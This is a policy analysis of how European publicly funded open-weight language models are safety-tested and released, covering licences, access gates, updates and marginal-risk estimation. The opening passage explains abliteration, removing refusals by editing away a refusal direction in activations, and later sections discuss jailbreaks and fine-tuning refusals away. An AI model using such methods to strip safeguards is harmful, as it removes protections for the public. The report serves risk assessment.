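This time the team also states how it removed the refusals. It used abliteration, which works because a model's tendency to refuse corresponds largely to one direction in its internal activity. A tester runs the model on harmful and harmless requests, measures the average difference in its internal states between the two, and edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. The model keeps its knowledge but loses most of its refusals. The test is realistic because attackers use the same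 technique. But abliteration teaches the model nothing new, so the test cannot show what an attacker might achieve by training the model further on specialist material.

The team also gave independent evaluators early access to Apertus, including the abliterated versions. This is probably the most important improvement, because the people who built the model had obvious reasons to want it published.

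The team has published more about its method than about its results. The technical report includes benchmark scores for both new models, the old ones and several open-weight competitors. The team keeps the criteria for its manual review secret because, it says, they could help malicious users, and it provides the review report only on request. An appendix of about three pages describes the review and the outside evaluators.

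Keeping the criteria secret is defensible, because a detailed list of what makes weapons instructions useful would help someone who wanted to build a weapon. But the secrecy is hard to reconcile with the team's promise in the report's introduction that "every claim in this report can therefore be traced to released artifacts". Readers cannot use released artifacts to check the judgement that Apertus 1.5 was safe to publish. They have to ask for the review report or trust the team. A developer can keep the questions secret and still publish the number of testers, the grading method and a comparison with other models.

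The Apertus weights went online in July, with a promise in the model card that a technical report would follow "in the coming weeks". The report appeared in October, too late for any outside researchers who found a problem in the safety testing to influence the release.

The published benchmarks now include WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. This improves on 2025, when none of the benchmarks were designed to measure what the model knew about weapons. The team consulted WMDP scores during development but did not try to lower them, because they also reflect general ability, and lowering them would probably make the model worse at ordinary biology too. High scores do not prove that a model can guide someone through an experiment, and they do not replace the manual review.

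For ordinary use, the team still trains Apertus to refuse. Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in its main instruction-tuning set (0.4 per cent) teach refusals. The team relies more on the later alignment stages, most directly on one that trains the model to follow the charter. Only the smaller model went through that stage, but the larger one does not seem more permissive as a result, at least with images. On an image-based safety test, the larger model gave safe answers 71.5 per cent of the time and the smaller one 62.0 per cent, compared with 82.0 per cent for Google's Gemma and 42.1 per cent for Mistral's Pixtral.

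### The gate on version 1.5

Apertus 1.5 also has a gate on Hugging Face. Users must log in, accept the Apache 2.0 licence and a new Acceptable Use Policy, and agree to share their email address and username with the developers. EPFL and its partners say the gate is meant to record that users have accepted the policy and to let the developers reach the people who run the model when there is an update, but they do not claim that it keeps anyone out.

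The second purpose is useful because a list of email addresses lets the team at least warn people who already have a copy. Swiss AI now promises new weights at least twice a year and urges users to switch to them every six months. These updates replace the output filter from 2025, since the team now handles requests to delete personal data by changing its training data. The same channel could carry a warning about a security flaw or dangerous capability found after release, although an attacker would have good reason to ignore it.

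The gate also does not cover copies of the model that other people republish. A Hugging Face user called andreasmartin offers *apertus-v1.5-8b-text*, a text-only conversion of the smaller model. The user added a gate that asks people to accept the same licence and policy, but the Swiss team had no technical way to require this, and the next person to upload a copy may not add one.

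## Release policies of other publicly funded builders

The Swiss team tested each version of Apertus for weapons knowledge and described at least part of its method. Several other public builders in Europe follow a simpler policy of publishing their models' weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, warning users if a model has had no safety training, and leaving safeguards to whoever builds a service on it. The European Commission uses the same licence for its own model but gives the weights only to organisations based in the EU.

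### What OpenEuroLLM has released

The EU's Digital Europe Programme supplies €20.6 million of OpenEuroLLM's €37.4 million budget, according to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*. The consortium announced its finished base model, the 9-billion-parameter Prelude, on 2 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026). Prelude appears to be the smaller of the two models that the consortium planned after its first year.

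The OpenEuroLLM consortium promised open data, code and weights, and has kept most of that promise. Its announcement, *Prelude 9B*, links to the weights, intermediate checkpoints, training code, logs and evaluation results, all under Apache 2.0. The data for the main phase of training is also public. The data for the final phase, about 2 trillion of the 10 trillion training tokens, was still being prepared, so outsiders could not yet repeat the whole run. A version trained to follow instructions was due within weeks, and the consortium has announced that the next model in the family will have 32 billion parameters.

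Prelude has not been "instruction-tuned, aligned, or safety-filtered", and it does not refuse requests. The consortium tells users to add safety measures before turning it into a chatbot. Prelude's published evaluations cover reading comprehension, general knowledge, grammar and similar skills, with extra tests in German, Norwegian and Finnish. The announcement mentions no test of hazardous knowledge.

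The model's lack of refusals matters less than the lack of a test for dangerous capabilities. A base model cannot hold a conversation, so a casual user with bad intentions would find it awkward to use, and a skilled attacker could have trained refusals away anyway. Without a test, the consortium cannot say what such an attacker would gain.

OpenEuroLLM also had little opportunity for such a test, because it was publishing checkpoints while Prelude was still training and its evaluation was "ongoing". The training software saved a checkpoint about every 20 billion tokens. Each published checkpoint came with a quick check in which the model completed four simple sentences, such as "The capital of France is...", in 36 languages. The consortium describes this as a way to see whether the model produces coherent text.

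OpenEuroLLM published its checkpoints in sequence for research rather than as a safety measure. Releasing checkpoints this way could improve safety if someone tested each one before publishing the next. A model's abilities mostly grow during training, so a worrying result halfway through would give the builder time to stop. The risk from an unfinished 9-billion-parameter model was probably small, but the same practice would be harder to defend for a much larger model.

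### Whether OpenEuroLLM has a safety condition for release

*Communication, Dissemination and Exploitation Strategy* (Ramírez Sánchez, 2025) gives the fullest account of the consortium's release plans. The plan covers datasets, software, reference models, pretrained models with their checkpoints, and post-trained models. The consortium is to choose formats and websites that maximise "accessibility, usability, and adoption". It also commits to complying with EU rules, including the AI Act, but the strategy does not specify any test that a model must pass before release or any result that would lead the consortium to withhold one.

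The strategy includes one kind of review before publication, in which partners must give each other 30 days' notice so they can settle conflicts over intellectual property or confidentiality. The rule appears in a passage about papers and abstracts and does not mention hazards. The consortium could extend it to model weights with little extra work, since the partners already have a procedure for raising objections.

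The measures of success that Ramírez Sánchez lists also point towards wide release. They include downloads, media coverage, industry partnerships and references in policy discussions, and none of them would detect misuse.

A presentation by OpenEuroLLM's coordinator, Jan Hajič, comes closer to stating a release condition. One slide reads "Models released based on evaluation results". The slide's other points concern standard benchmarks, tests in every language and keeping test questions out of the training data, so he probably meant that a model should perform well enough to be worth publishing. That wording could also cover a safety test, but the slide does not mention one.

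OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* sets the same due date, 31 January 2028, for the final models and the evaluation report, which will cover "multilingual and regulatory aspects". This makes it harder for a formal evaluation to influence the last release. The evaluators will presumably have results earlier, and the regulatory part may include safety, but the consortium can meet both deadlines without showing outsiders the findings before it releases the weights.

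The strategy, the schedule and the Prelude announcement set no safety condition. The grant agreement with the Commission could still contain one, although the call for proposals required the winner to release its model under an open licence.

### EuroLLM-22B

EuroLLM released its 22-billion-parameter model in December 2025. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how much of each model its developers publish, lists the licence as Apache 2.0 and the funder as Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Unlike OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM has published a finished assistant as well as a base model.

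The team made the assistant by fine-tuning the base model on about 10.6 million examples, as described in *EuroLLM-22B*. Many of the questions came from public datasets. The team used other open models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, to write new answers, and a separate scoring model to pick the best one. The technical report describes no separate stage for teaching refusals, so EuroLLM probably learned to refuse from examples in the datasets and the other models' answers.

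That makes the model's behaviour hard to predict from how it was trained. The project's own benchmarks cover following instructions, general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and translation, but none is designed to measure how the model handles harmful requests or what it knows about weapons.

The Swiss team tested a preview of EuroLLM-22B and found that it resisted simple jailbreaks better than Apertus. That result may not hold for the final model, because the EuroLLM team substantially changed its instruction data for the release. The test also measured only whether the model would answer, not what it could do with its refusals removed.

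The project's warnings are more about reliability than misuse. utter-project's *EuroMoE 2.6B A0.6B 2512*, which describes a smaller base model in the same family, warns that the model may produce harmful content or false statements because it has not been aligned to human preferences. The warning is useful to a developer who wants a well-behaved chatbot, but it doesn't indicate how much the model would help someone who wants harmful content.

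### The European Commission's own model

The Commission's translation department, DG Translation, announced the EU Institutional LLM on 16 July 2026. The department built it by continuing the pretraining of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, on Euramis, a database of professionally translated texts from the EU institutions. Slator (2026), a trade publication for the translation industry, reports that the new model beat the original Mixtral in every language on a test made from EU texts. The Commission's document summariser already uses the new model.

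The Commission released a base model and an instruction-following version under Apache 2.0, but only legal entities based in the EU can get access. This excludes private individuals, even those living in the EU, though a newly registered EU company would seem to qualify. Slator does not report how the Commission checks eligibility.

The restriction to EU organisations seems to serve an industrial aim, and security is an unlikely reason for it. Before the release, the European Commission presented the project as a contribution to European sovereign AI and described the intended users as EU public administrations, small businesses, universities and non-governmental organisations.

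The restriction would do very little to stop attackers, because anyone can download the original Mixtral. It protects only what the Commission added, which is better coverage of the EU's languages and a great deal of legislative and administrative text. An attacker looking for help with a pathogen would lose almost nothing by using Mistral's version.

The Commission also chose a licence that works against its own restriction. Apache 2.0 permits redistribution, so unless recipients also sign a separate agreement, a firm in Lyon that obtains the model lawfully can post it online for anyone in the world. The Commission could have forbidden recipients to pass its version on, because Apache 2.0 lets people who modify a work publish their changes under different terms.

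### Other European projects

Spain, Germany and France have also funded models, and the developers give similar warnings about them. Spain's 40-billion-parameter ALIA model comes with its training scripts under Apache 2.0. The *ALIA-40b Model Card* cautions that the base version may produce "inappropriate, misleading, biased, or unsafe" outputs and strongly recommends further training before deployment.

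TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for 19 European languages, received funding from the European Commission and used the LUMI supercomputer in Finland. Its developers state in *TildeOpen 30b* that they have not yet adapted it to follow instructions or aligned it with safety features. They plan to build a specialised translation model next. That specialisation probably makes the official product less useful to attackers, but they can still train the general model for other purposes.

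Germany's OpenGPT-X project went further by tuning its model, Teuken-7B, for chat. The model covers all 24 official EU languages and is free to download under Apache 2.0, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *OpenGPT-X*. LINAGORA and OpenLLM-France built an 8-billion-parameter base model, described in their *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base*, with financing from France's public investment bank.

The table compares BLOOM, the 2022 model from the BigScience collaboration, with Apertus and the newer projects. BLOOM differs most in its licence, which forbids certain uses. "None found" means that the project's published material contained no sign of the item, and a dash means unknown.

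| Project | Public funder | Largest model | What is published | Licence | Gate | Dangerous-capability test | Updates or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss federal university system | 70 billion parameters | Weights, code, data or scripts | Apache 2.0, plus a use policy | Login, accepted terms, email address | Manual review and outside evaluators | New weights at least twice a year |
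| OpenEuroLLM | EU, Digital Europe | 9 billion | Weights, checkpoints, code, logs, most data | Apache 2.0 | None found | None found | Larger models planned; no withdrawal plan found |
| EuroLLM | EU, Horizon Europe | 22 billion | Weights, web data, instruction data, code | Apache 2.0 | — | None found | Improved 9-billion model issued with the 22-billion one |
| EU Institutional LLM | European Commission | Built on Mixtral 8x7B | Base and instruction-following weights | Apache 2.0 | EU legal entities only | None found | Later versions planned |
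| ALIA | Spanish government | 40 billion | Weights, training scripts | Apache 2.0 | — | — | — |
| OpenGPT-X | German government | 7 billion | Weights | Apache 2.0 | — | — | — |
| BLOOM | French state, through computing time | 176 billion | Weights, data, code | Restricts some uses | — | — | — |

Apertus is the only project in the table with a known test for dangerous capabilities. The comparison is not entirely fair to the others, since Apertus is larger than most of them and developers have less reason to worry about a 7-billion-parameter model focused on translation. But ALIA and EuroLLM are not tiny, and OpenEuroLLM's next model will have more than three times as many parameters as Prelude.

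### Permissive licences

A licence is permission from the copyright holder. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the work. People who pass on a modified copy must include the licence, keep the existing copyright notices and state that they changed the files. They do not have to publish their changes or ask for the builder's approval.

The European Parliament's AI centre used this freedom to publish an adapted version of EuroLLM, EuroLLM-22B-EU-legislative, on Hugging Face. Public funders hope for this kind of reuse, and a requirement to ask permission first would have slowed it.

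EuroLLM's Apache 2.0 licence contains no list of forbidden uses, so misusing the model, for example by adapting it for fraud, does not by itself breach the licence.

Apache 2.0 is also irrevocable for people who keep to its terms. If a builder discovers a dangerous capability a year after release, it can stop distributing the model, but it cannot cancel earlier recipients' permission to use the weights and share them. Meta's Llama licence is revocable, so users may worry about losing permission to use the model. A public builder has to choose between reassuring honest users that the model will stay available and keeping a legal power to withdraw it.

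### Licences that forbid certain uses

A use-restricted licence such as BLOOM's grants similar freedoms, except for the uses it lists as prohibited. Such licences usually require anyone who shares the model or a derivative to pass on the same restrictions, so they can legally bind later owners too.

A licence that lists forbidden uses works best against people who have something to lose. A company's lawyers will read the list, and a bank is unlikely to build a product that breaches it. The licence also helps if someone publicly advertises a derivative for a forbidden use, because the builder can point to the breach and ask the hosting website to delete the derivative without having to show that anyone committed a crime.

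Private misuse is much harder to act against, because the builder has to learn that it happened, identify the person, and sue in a court with jurisdiction over them. Someone planning a chemical attack already faces a long prison sentence, so the threat of a copyright claim will hardly deter them.

The restrictions may also leave legitimate users unsure whether a borderline activity is allowed. They can conflict with a funder's demand for an open-source release, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of use. A project that has promised an open-source model therefore has good reason to choose Apache 2.0, even if its staff would prefer to ban weapons work.

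As a middle course, Apertus combines Apache 2.0 with a separate use policy. Such a policy binds the people who accept it, but it is much less clear that it binds someone who gets a copy from a third party, because Apache 2.0 lets the third party redistribute the weights without requiring the recipient to accept further terms.

### Click-through gates

A click-through gate requires users to fill in a form before they can download the files. Websites such as Hugging Face can approve each request automatically or hold it for the builder to review. Automatic approval requires no work from the builder and lets researchers start at once. Manual approval lets the builder turn people away, but a small university team would struggle to check thousands of applicants, and a careful impostor could still get through.

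When approval is automatic, anyone who accepts the terms gets access, so the gate gives the builder only a record of who accepted and perhaps a contact list.

The text-only copy of Apertus 1.5 that andreasmartin published shows how quickly the builder loses even these benefits. The official version needs a special version of the standard software. To make the copy, andreasmartin removed the parts that handle images and sound, which reduced the model from roughly 9 billion parameters to 8.05 billion, and put the rest in a format that common programs already support. The text model's weights are exact copies, apart from 200 small additions for special symbols.

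People who want this version go to andreasmartin's page and do not see the Swiss team's page. They click through andreasmartin's imitation of the original gate, which approves everyone automatically, but their addresses are not added to the Swiss team's contact list. The page showed 144 downloads in a month, and anyone who downloaded the model could legally publish another copy without a form.

andreasmartin kept the copyright notices, included the use policy, listed every change and told users that the conversion was unofficial, and nothing suggests bad intent. The gate stopped controlling access to the model because someone wanted to make the model more convenient. The new version is also easier to fine-tune because it works with Unsloth, a popular fine-tuning program. This helps students with one graphics card, but it would also help an attacker remove the refusals.

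If a model can be freely redistributed, an access form screens only the people who download it from the original source. An attacker can avoid the form once one person has completed it honestly and shared the files. Making the form stricter would not help much, and might even increase demand for copies that don't require it.

### Restricting who may receive the weights

Limiting recipients can protect against misuse better than a form can if the builder checks who they are and forbids them to share the model. An attacker must then pass the check, steal a copy or find a recipient who will break the agreement. The builder can also warn all the recipients when it finds a flaw, because it knows who they are.

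The protection weakens as the list grows. Suppose each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10 per cent with 100 recipients and about 63 per cent with 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a rule that admits every company and university in the EU cannot keep a model secret for long, even if nearly all of them behave well.

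In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers and prohibited commercial use. Someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. Because copies work as well as the original, a single leak is enough to defeat limits on access.

A restriction can still be worthwhile if a delay is useful. For example, it might give software companies a few weeks to repair weaknesses that a new model can find. The builder would then have to choose a small group of recipients for their defensive work and forbid redistribution. Neither condition applies to the EU Institutional LLM, and it is hard to see what a delay would achieve for a model whose original is already public.

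### Updates after release

Builders can also plan for problems they miss before release. Apertus has the clearest arrangement, with new weights at least twice a year and a way to contact registered users. But fixing a model does not fix the derivatives already made from it. If EuroLLM corrected a flaw in its 22-billion-parameter model, the European Parliament would have to repeat its adaptation on the new version. If Apertus corrected one, andreasmartin would have to repeat the conversion to update the text-only copy.

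Project funding can end just when safety work after release becomes most important. OpenEuroLLM's published schedule ends on the day its final models are due. The project aims to build a lasting community around the models, and volunteers or member universities may well keep maintaining them. But the schedule does not name anyone to collect reports of misuse, retest the models as attack methods improve, or issue corrected weights after January 2028.

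## How to estimate the risk added by one more open model

A test can show that a model will explain part of a dangerous laboratory procedure once someone has removed its refusals. The developer still has to work out whether releasing the model would make an attack more likely, since an attacker may already have a search engine, textbooks and several downloadable models that explain the same thing. Marginal risk is the risk with the new model in circulation minus the risk without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes absolute risk, the total amount, as harder to measure because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. A developer estimating marginal risk can at least give the new model and an existing one the same test.

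### The six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted threat modelling, a method that computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, with what resources and in what way.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
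3. Describe the technical and legal defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six showed on its own that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

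Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two examples. They found that open image models had added considerable risk of fake sexual pictures of real people, because someone could fine-tune a model on a particular person and pass it to people with no technical skill. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for this and defenders could use open models too. That judgement dates from February 2024, when they knew of no attacker who had succeeded in using an open model this way, and it assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. A builder would have to redo the assessment for a model released today.

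### A public model and a biological threat

An estimate could start with a public model with 70 billion parameters, the size of the larger Apertus, and a small group that wants to grow and release a known disease agent. The members have some university biology and a modest budget, but no experience with dangerous organisms. They would use a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests, mostly to ask why an experiment had failed. These details affect the estimate because a state laboratory would probably learn nothing from the model, while a lone teenager might be unable to act on its advice.

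The group could also try without the new model, using published papers, web searches and other open models. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 that found language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. They add that information may not be the main barrier. Both studies tested much weaker models than people can download now, so a builder can't use the results as today's baseline.

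Some companies already screen orders for synthetic DNA and check who their customers are. If an attack happened anyway, health authorities could use contact tracing, quarantine and stockpiled vaccines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists all of these defences, but finds little concrete evidence of how well they work against attackers who use AI.

The hardest step is finding evidence of added risk. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI looked for it before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss. Researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. They then compared this version with other open models and found that it might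 slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models, but did not substantially advance them.

The modified gpt-oss also did worse than OpenAI o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger. That comparison is closer to a test of absolute risk, because OpenAI had already decided to accept o3's level of risk. Only the comparison with other open models shows what gpt-oss would add to the models that anyone could already download. Wallace and colleagues worked for OpenAI, which wanted to publish the model, so an outside team's result would be stronger evidence.

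A public builder could run a cheaper version by asking its own model and the best downloadable rival the same questions. The Swiss team's 2025 weapons test lacked this comparison. Experts should grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

A trial with human volunteers would provide better evidence. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such trials typically compare a model with web search, although a comparison with other language models could be more useful for estimating what a particular release adds. A trial could make both comparisons by giving three groups the same harmless substitute task. One group would have only the internet, the second would also have the best existing open model, and the third would have the internet and the new model. The difference between the first two groups' results would show how much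 open models had already added, and any further improvement in the third group would be the new model's marginal contribution.

New defences are possible but slow to put in place. Governments could require DNA screening everywhere, and AI may speed up the development of treatments, but nobody can produce and distribute a vaccine in the afternoon it takes to download a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage over defenders in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

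Finally, the builder should state what it does not know, which in this example includes how often novices fail because they lack advice rather than manual skill, and whether its testers brought out the model's full capabilities. It should also name the rival model it used as a baseline, since the conclusion holds only if attackers can obtain that model and run it.

### A simplified expression

For a rough first estimate, a builder can reduce the main comparison to one line:

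added harm = *k* × *G* × *N* × *T*

Here *G* is the gap in capability, *N* is the number of people able to use the new model for the harm in question, and *T* is the time until another open model catches up. The constant *k* converts the result into expected harm, and depends on how severe the harm is and how good the defences are. The gap is:

*G* = max(0, new − old)

"New" is the new model's ability with its safeguards removed, and "old" is the ability of the best model attackers can already obtain, also without safeguards. The "max" means that *G* is the difference or zero, whichever is larger, because attackers can ignore a worse model.

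The builder has to do the calculation separately for each kind of harm and then add the results. A single average could hide the fact that a model is unusually good at virology if it is poor at most other things. The builder also has to measure harm in absolute terms, such as expected deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why by noting that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

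This expression is a simplification, and nobody knows the value of *k*. It also treats every point of capability as equally important, though ten extra points might change nothing or might get a novice past the one step where everyone gets stuck. It is more useful for comparing two possible releases, or for seeing which factor matters most, than for predicting how many people would be hurt.

### Three cases with invented numbers

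Suppose testers score models from 0 to 100 on one kind of harm, and *k* is 1. All the numbers in the table are invented, and the results are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

| Case | New model | Best obtainable model | Gap | People able to use it | Months until another catches up | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the baseline | 40 | 60 | 0 | 5,000 | Any | 0 |
| Above the baseline for a few months | 70 | 60 | 10 | 500 | 4 | 20,000 |
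| Below overall, but better in one language | 35 in that language | 25 in that language | 10 | 30 | 18 | 5,400 |

A model below the baseline adds no risk, however many people download it. Most public builders in Europe would probably say their models are below it, but they would need a test to support that claim.

The model that leads by ten points adds harm until a rival catches up. If that took a year instead of four months, the result would triple to 60,000. If the model needed expensive servers and only 50 people could run it, the result would drop to 2,000. The calculation also assumes that the lead stays at ten points until a rival catches up. If rivals closed the gap steadily, the lead would average five points and the added harm would be half as large.

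The third model scores 40 overall against a baseline of 60, but it is ten points ahead in one small language. Few people can use that lead, but it lasts longer because companies have little commercial reason to compete in that language. Whether the lead gives someone a real advantage depends on the harm. Someone who needs laboratory advice can ask a stronger model in English and translate the answer, so the third model would give them almost no advantage. Translation helps less with a phishing email, a message that tricks someone into giving away a password, because it has to sound as if a local colleague wrote it.

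### The objection from a rising baseline

Once a more capable model is released, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose ten builders each release a model, two months apart, and each model scores three points higher than the one before. If 500 people can use them, each release adds 3 points × 500 people × 2 months = 3,000 to the estimated risk, and all ten add 30,000.

The same ten models can also be measured against the best one available before the series began. The gap is then three points for the first two months, six for the next two, and so on up to 30. The total over the whole period is 165,000, more than five times the earlier figure. The expression leaves out the difference because it counts a model's contribution only until another model catches up. Attackers keep the capability after that, but no builder's estimate includes it.

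*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for estimating the risk a new model adds. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every model can look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic.

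Other industries also compare new products with old ones, but their comparisons tend to raise safety standards. Williams and colleagues describe a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. For AI models, the baseline is the most dangerous tool an attacker can already get, so each release that raises it gives the next developer room to release a more dangerous model.

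*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, attacks the idea more bluntly, as an excuse for taking unacceptable risks. The comments raise the case of three developers whose risks are independent and 80 per cent each. If these are risks of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 99.2 per cent. With only two developers it would still be 96 per cent, so each developer can truthfully claim to add only about three percentage points.

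The time factor *T* creates a similar problem. A builder that expects a rival to publish an equally capable model next month can count its own release as almost harmless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies accounted for the models they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. A builder can guard against this by repeating the calculation with a much longer *T*, as if the rival never published.

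Defenders of the marginal-risk approach reasonably reply that withholding one model does not remove the others from circulation. If ten equally capable models are already on Hugging Face, withholding an eleventh deprives hospitals and translators of a tool and barely hinders attackers. The growing total risk is a problem, but governments are better placed than the eleventh model's builder to deal with it, for example by improving biosecurity.

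This reply works well for a model below the baseline, because its release does not raise the baseline for anyone else. It works badly for a public model at the frontier, whose release would raise it. Releasing such a model could also affect the safeguards on hosted models. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six companies had safety policies that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to weaken its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones, and that model could be a public one with downloadable weights. OpenAI could do this only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announced the change publicly, and its safeguards remained stronger than the other developer's.

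The simplest remedy is to report two numbers, one relative to the best model available now and one relative to a baseline from a fixed date, and to set a limit on the second. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* supports part of this, calling it a "slippery slope" to decide on an open release by comparing it with the previous one.

### Ease of use, cost and a trusted name

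The expression gives zero for any model below the baseline, even one that attackers would find easier to use. Williams and colleagues explain why that may be wrong. Even when an equally capable and less protected model already exists, they argue, a company could weaken its safeguards without adding to the risk of misuse only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together.

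All three could fail for a public model. Newspapers may report on a national model that readers can try for free, while a stronger Chinese model with an unfamiliar name gets little attention. An attacker may also trust a university not to have hidden anything in the software. A small model can run on a laptop even if the best one needs a rented server. Two models with different strengths might help an attacker more than either alone, for example if one understands a local language and the other is better at programming.

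A builder can include cost and awareness by calculating the gap separately for each group of attackers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best open model scores 60 but needs a server, and the best model that runs on a laptop scores 30. A new laptop model that scores 40 is below the best open model, but it adds ten points for attackers who have only a laptop.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, suggest considering four groups, from least to most capable: ordinary users, who rely on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools; skilled developers, who can fine-tune a model on one machine; professional teams; and actors with money, data and computing power comparable to the model developer's. They caution against treating these groups separately, so the estimate for ordinary users should include the derivatives that more skilled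 people are likely to publish.

These effects are probably small for the worst harms. Williams and colleagues themselves think switching between models is usually easy, though moving from a hosted model to an open one may be harder. Someone prepared to work for months on a biological weapon can take an evening to find the best model. Convenience matters more for opportunistic crimes such as fraud, which a person might not attempt if it took any effort.

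### When closed models count as part of the baseline

The most capable models are often closed, hosted ones, and the baseline should include them only at the level of capability attackers can actually reach. A commercial chatbot may be more capable than a new open model, but it is of little use to an attacker if it refuses the question or the company closes the account. If the baseline counted the chatbot's full capability, a builder could claim that its open model adds no risk.

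The risk from closed models isn't zero either. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed releases are safe, since researchers have found ways around these models' safeguards. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, and Tse and colleagues note that this can override refusals.

Suppose a closed model would score 90 without safeguards, but attackers can get only 50 points of help from it, and the best open model scores 60. The baseline is 60, and a new open model that scores 70 adds 10 points. If a new jailbreak let attackers get 75 points of help from the closed model, the baseline would rise to 75 and the new open model would appear to add nothing.

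In this example, which also uses invented numbers, the company can block the jailbreak next week and bring the baseline back down to 60, but by then the builder may have published a model it can't recall. A builder should therefore count a broken safeguard in the baseline only for as long as it is likely to stay broken. After that, the new model's ten-point lead counts in full.

### Where the international reports and frameworks stand

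Support for using marginal risk to assess openness has become more cautious. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by this measure. The 2026 edition presents it as "one approach". It calls the estimates complex and dependent on context, and warns that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one even if each release seems acceptable.

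*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes AI developers for using different baselines from one another, so regulators and the public can't easily compare two developers' claims that their models add little risk. Established safety-critical industries mostly judge risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, against a stable baseline. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of companies' safety policies, marks Google DeepMind down for allowing comparisons with competitors to justify deployment decisions.

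The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, still defends the basic idea. It considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model creates more risk than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools" would. This comparison helps a company decide which dangers deserve expensive tests, since it would make little sense to restrict a model for repeating what is in a school textbook.

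Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights and so has a commercial interest in the rules. They keep the comparison with existing tools and models, but add a worst-case test of what a well-resourced attacker could do by fine-tuning the weights. They also want developers to review periodically whether successive releases have together changed what is acceptable. A model that adds little risk compared with existing ones can therefore still fail because the total risk has become too high. They think the limit should depend partly on how well society can withstand an attack, so a model might be acceptable in a country with strong biosecurity but not in one without it.

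They also recommend repeating tests when a model's training data, architecture or use of tools changes materially. This would apply to an update such as Apertus 1.5. For models well below the frontier, they ask only for simplified evaluation and self-governance by the community, which a small university team could manage. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes that the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety and context.

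None of these documents supplies the missing measurements. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the risk that open models add beyond closed ones as still unclear.

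## How capable public models are beside other downloadable models

A public model helps an attacker only where it is better than the models already online. Apertus 1.5 and EuroLLM-22B are well behind the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. No common index ranks them all, but separate tests overlap enough to show a wide gap. The best public model from outside Europe is closer, but it still trails several commercial models that anyone can download.

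### Scores on a common index

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own benchmarks, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 includes tests of office work, programming, computer-based scientific research, physics and factual knowledge. The index measures general ability, not danger, but a model needs much the same ability to help someone plan an attack or understand a failed experiment. The table shows some open-weight models' scores in November 2026.

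| Model | Builder | Total parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 2.8 trillion | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 552 billion | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI, China | 753 billion | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines, US | 594 billion | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | 1 trillion | 30 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 1.1 trillion | 26 |
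| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 27 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon | MBZUAI, United Arab Emirates | 375 billion | 18 |
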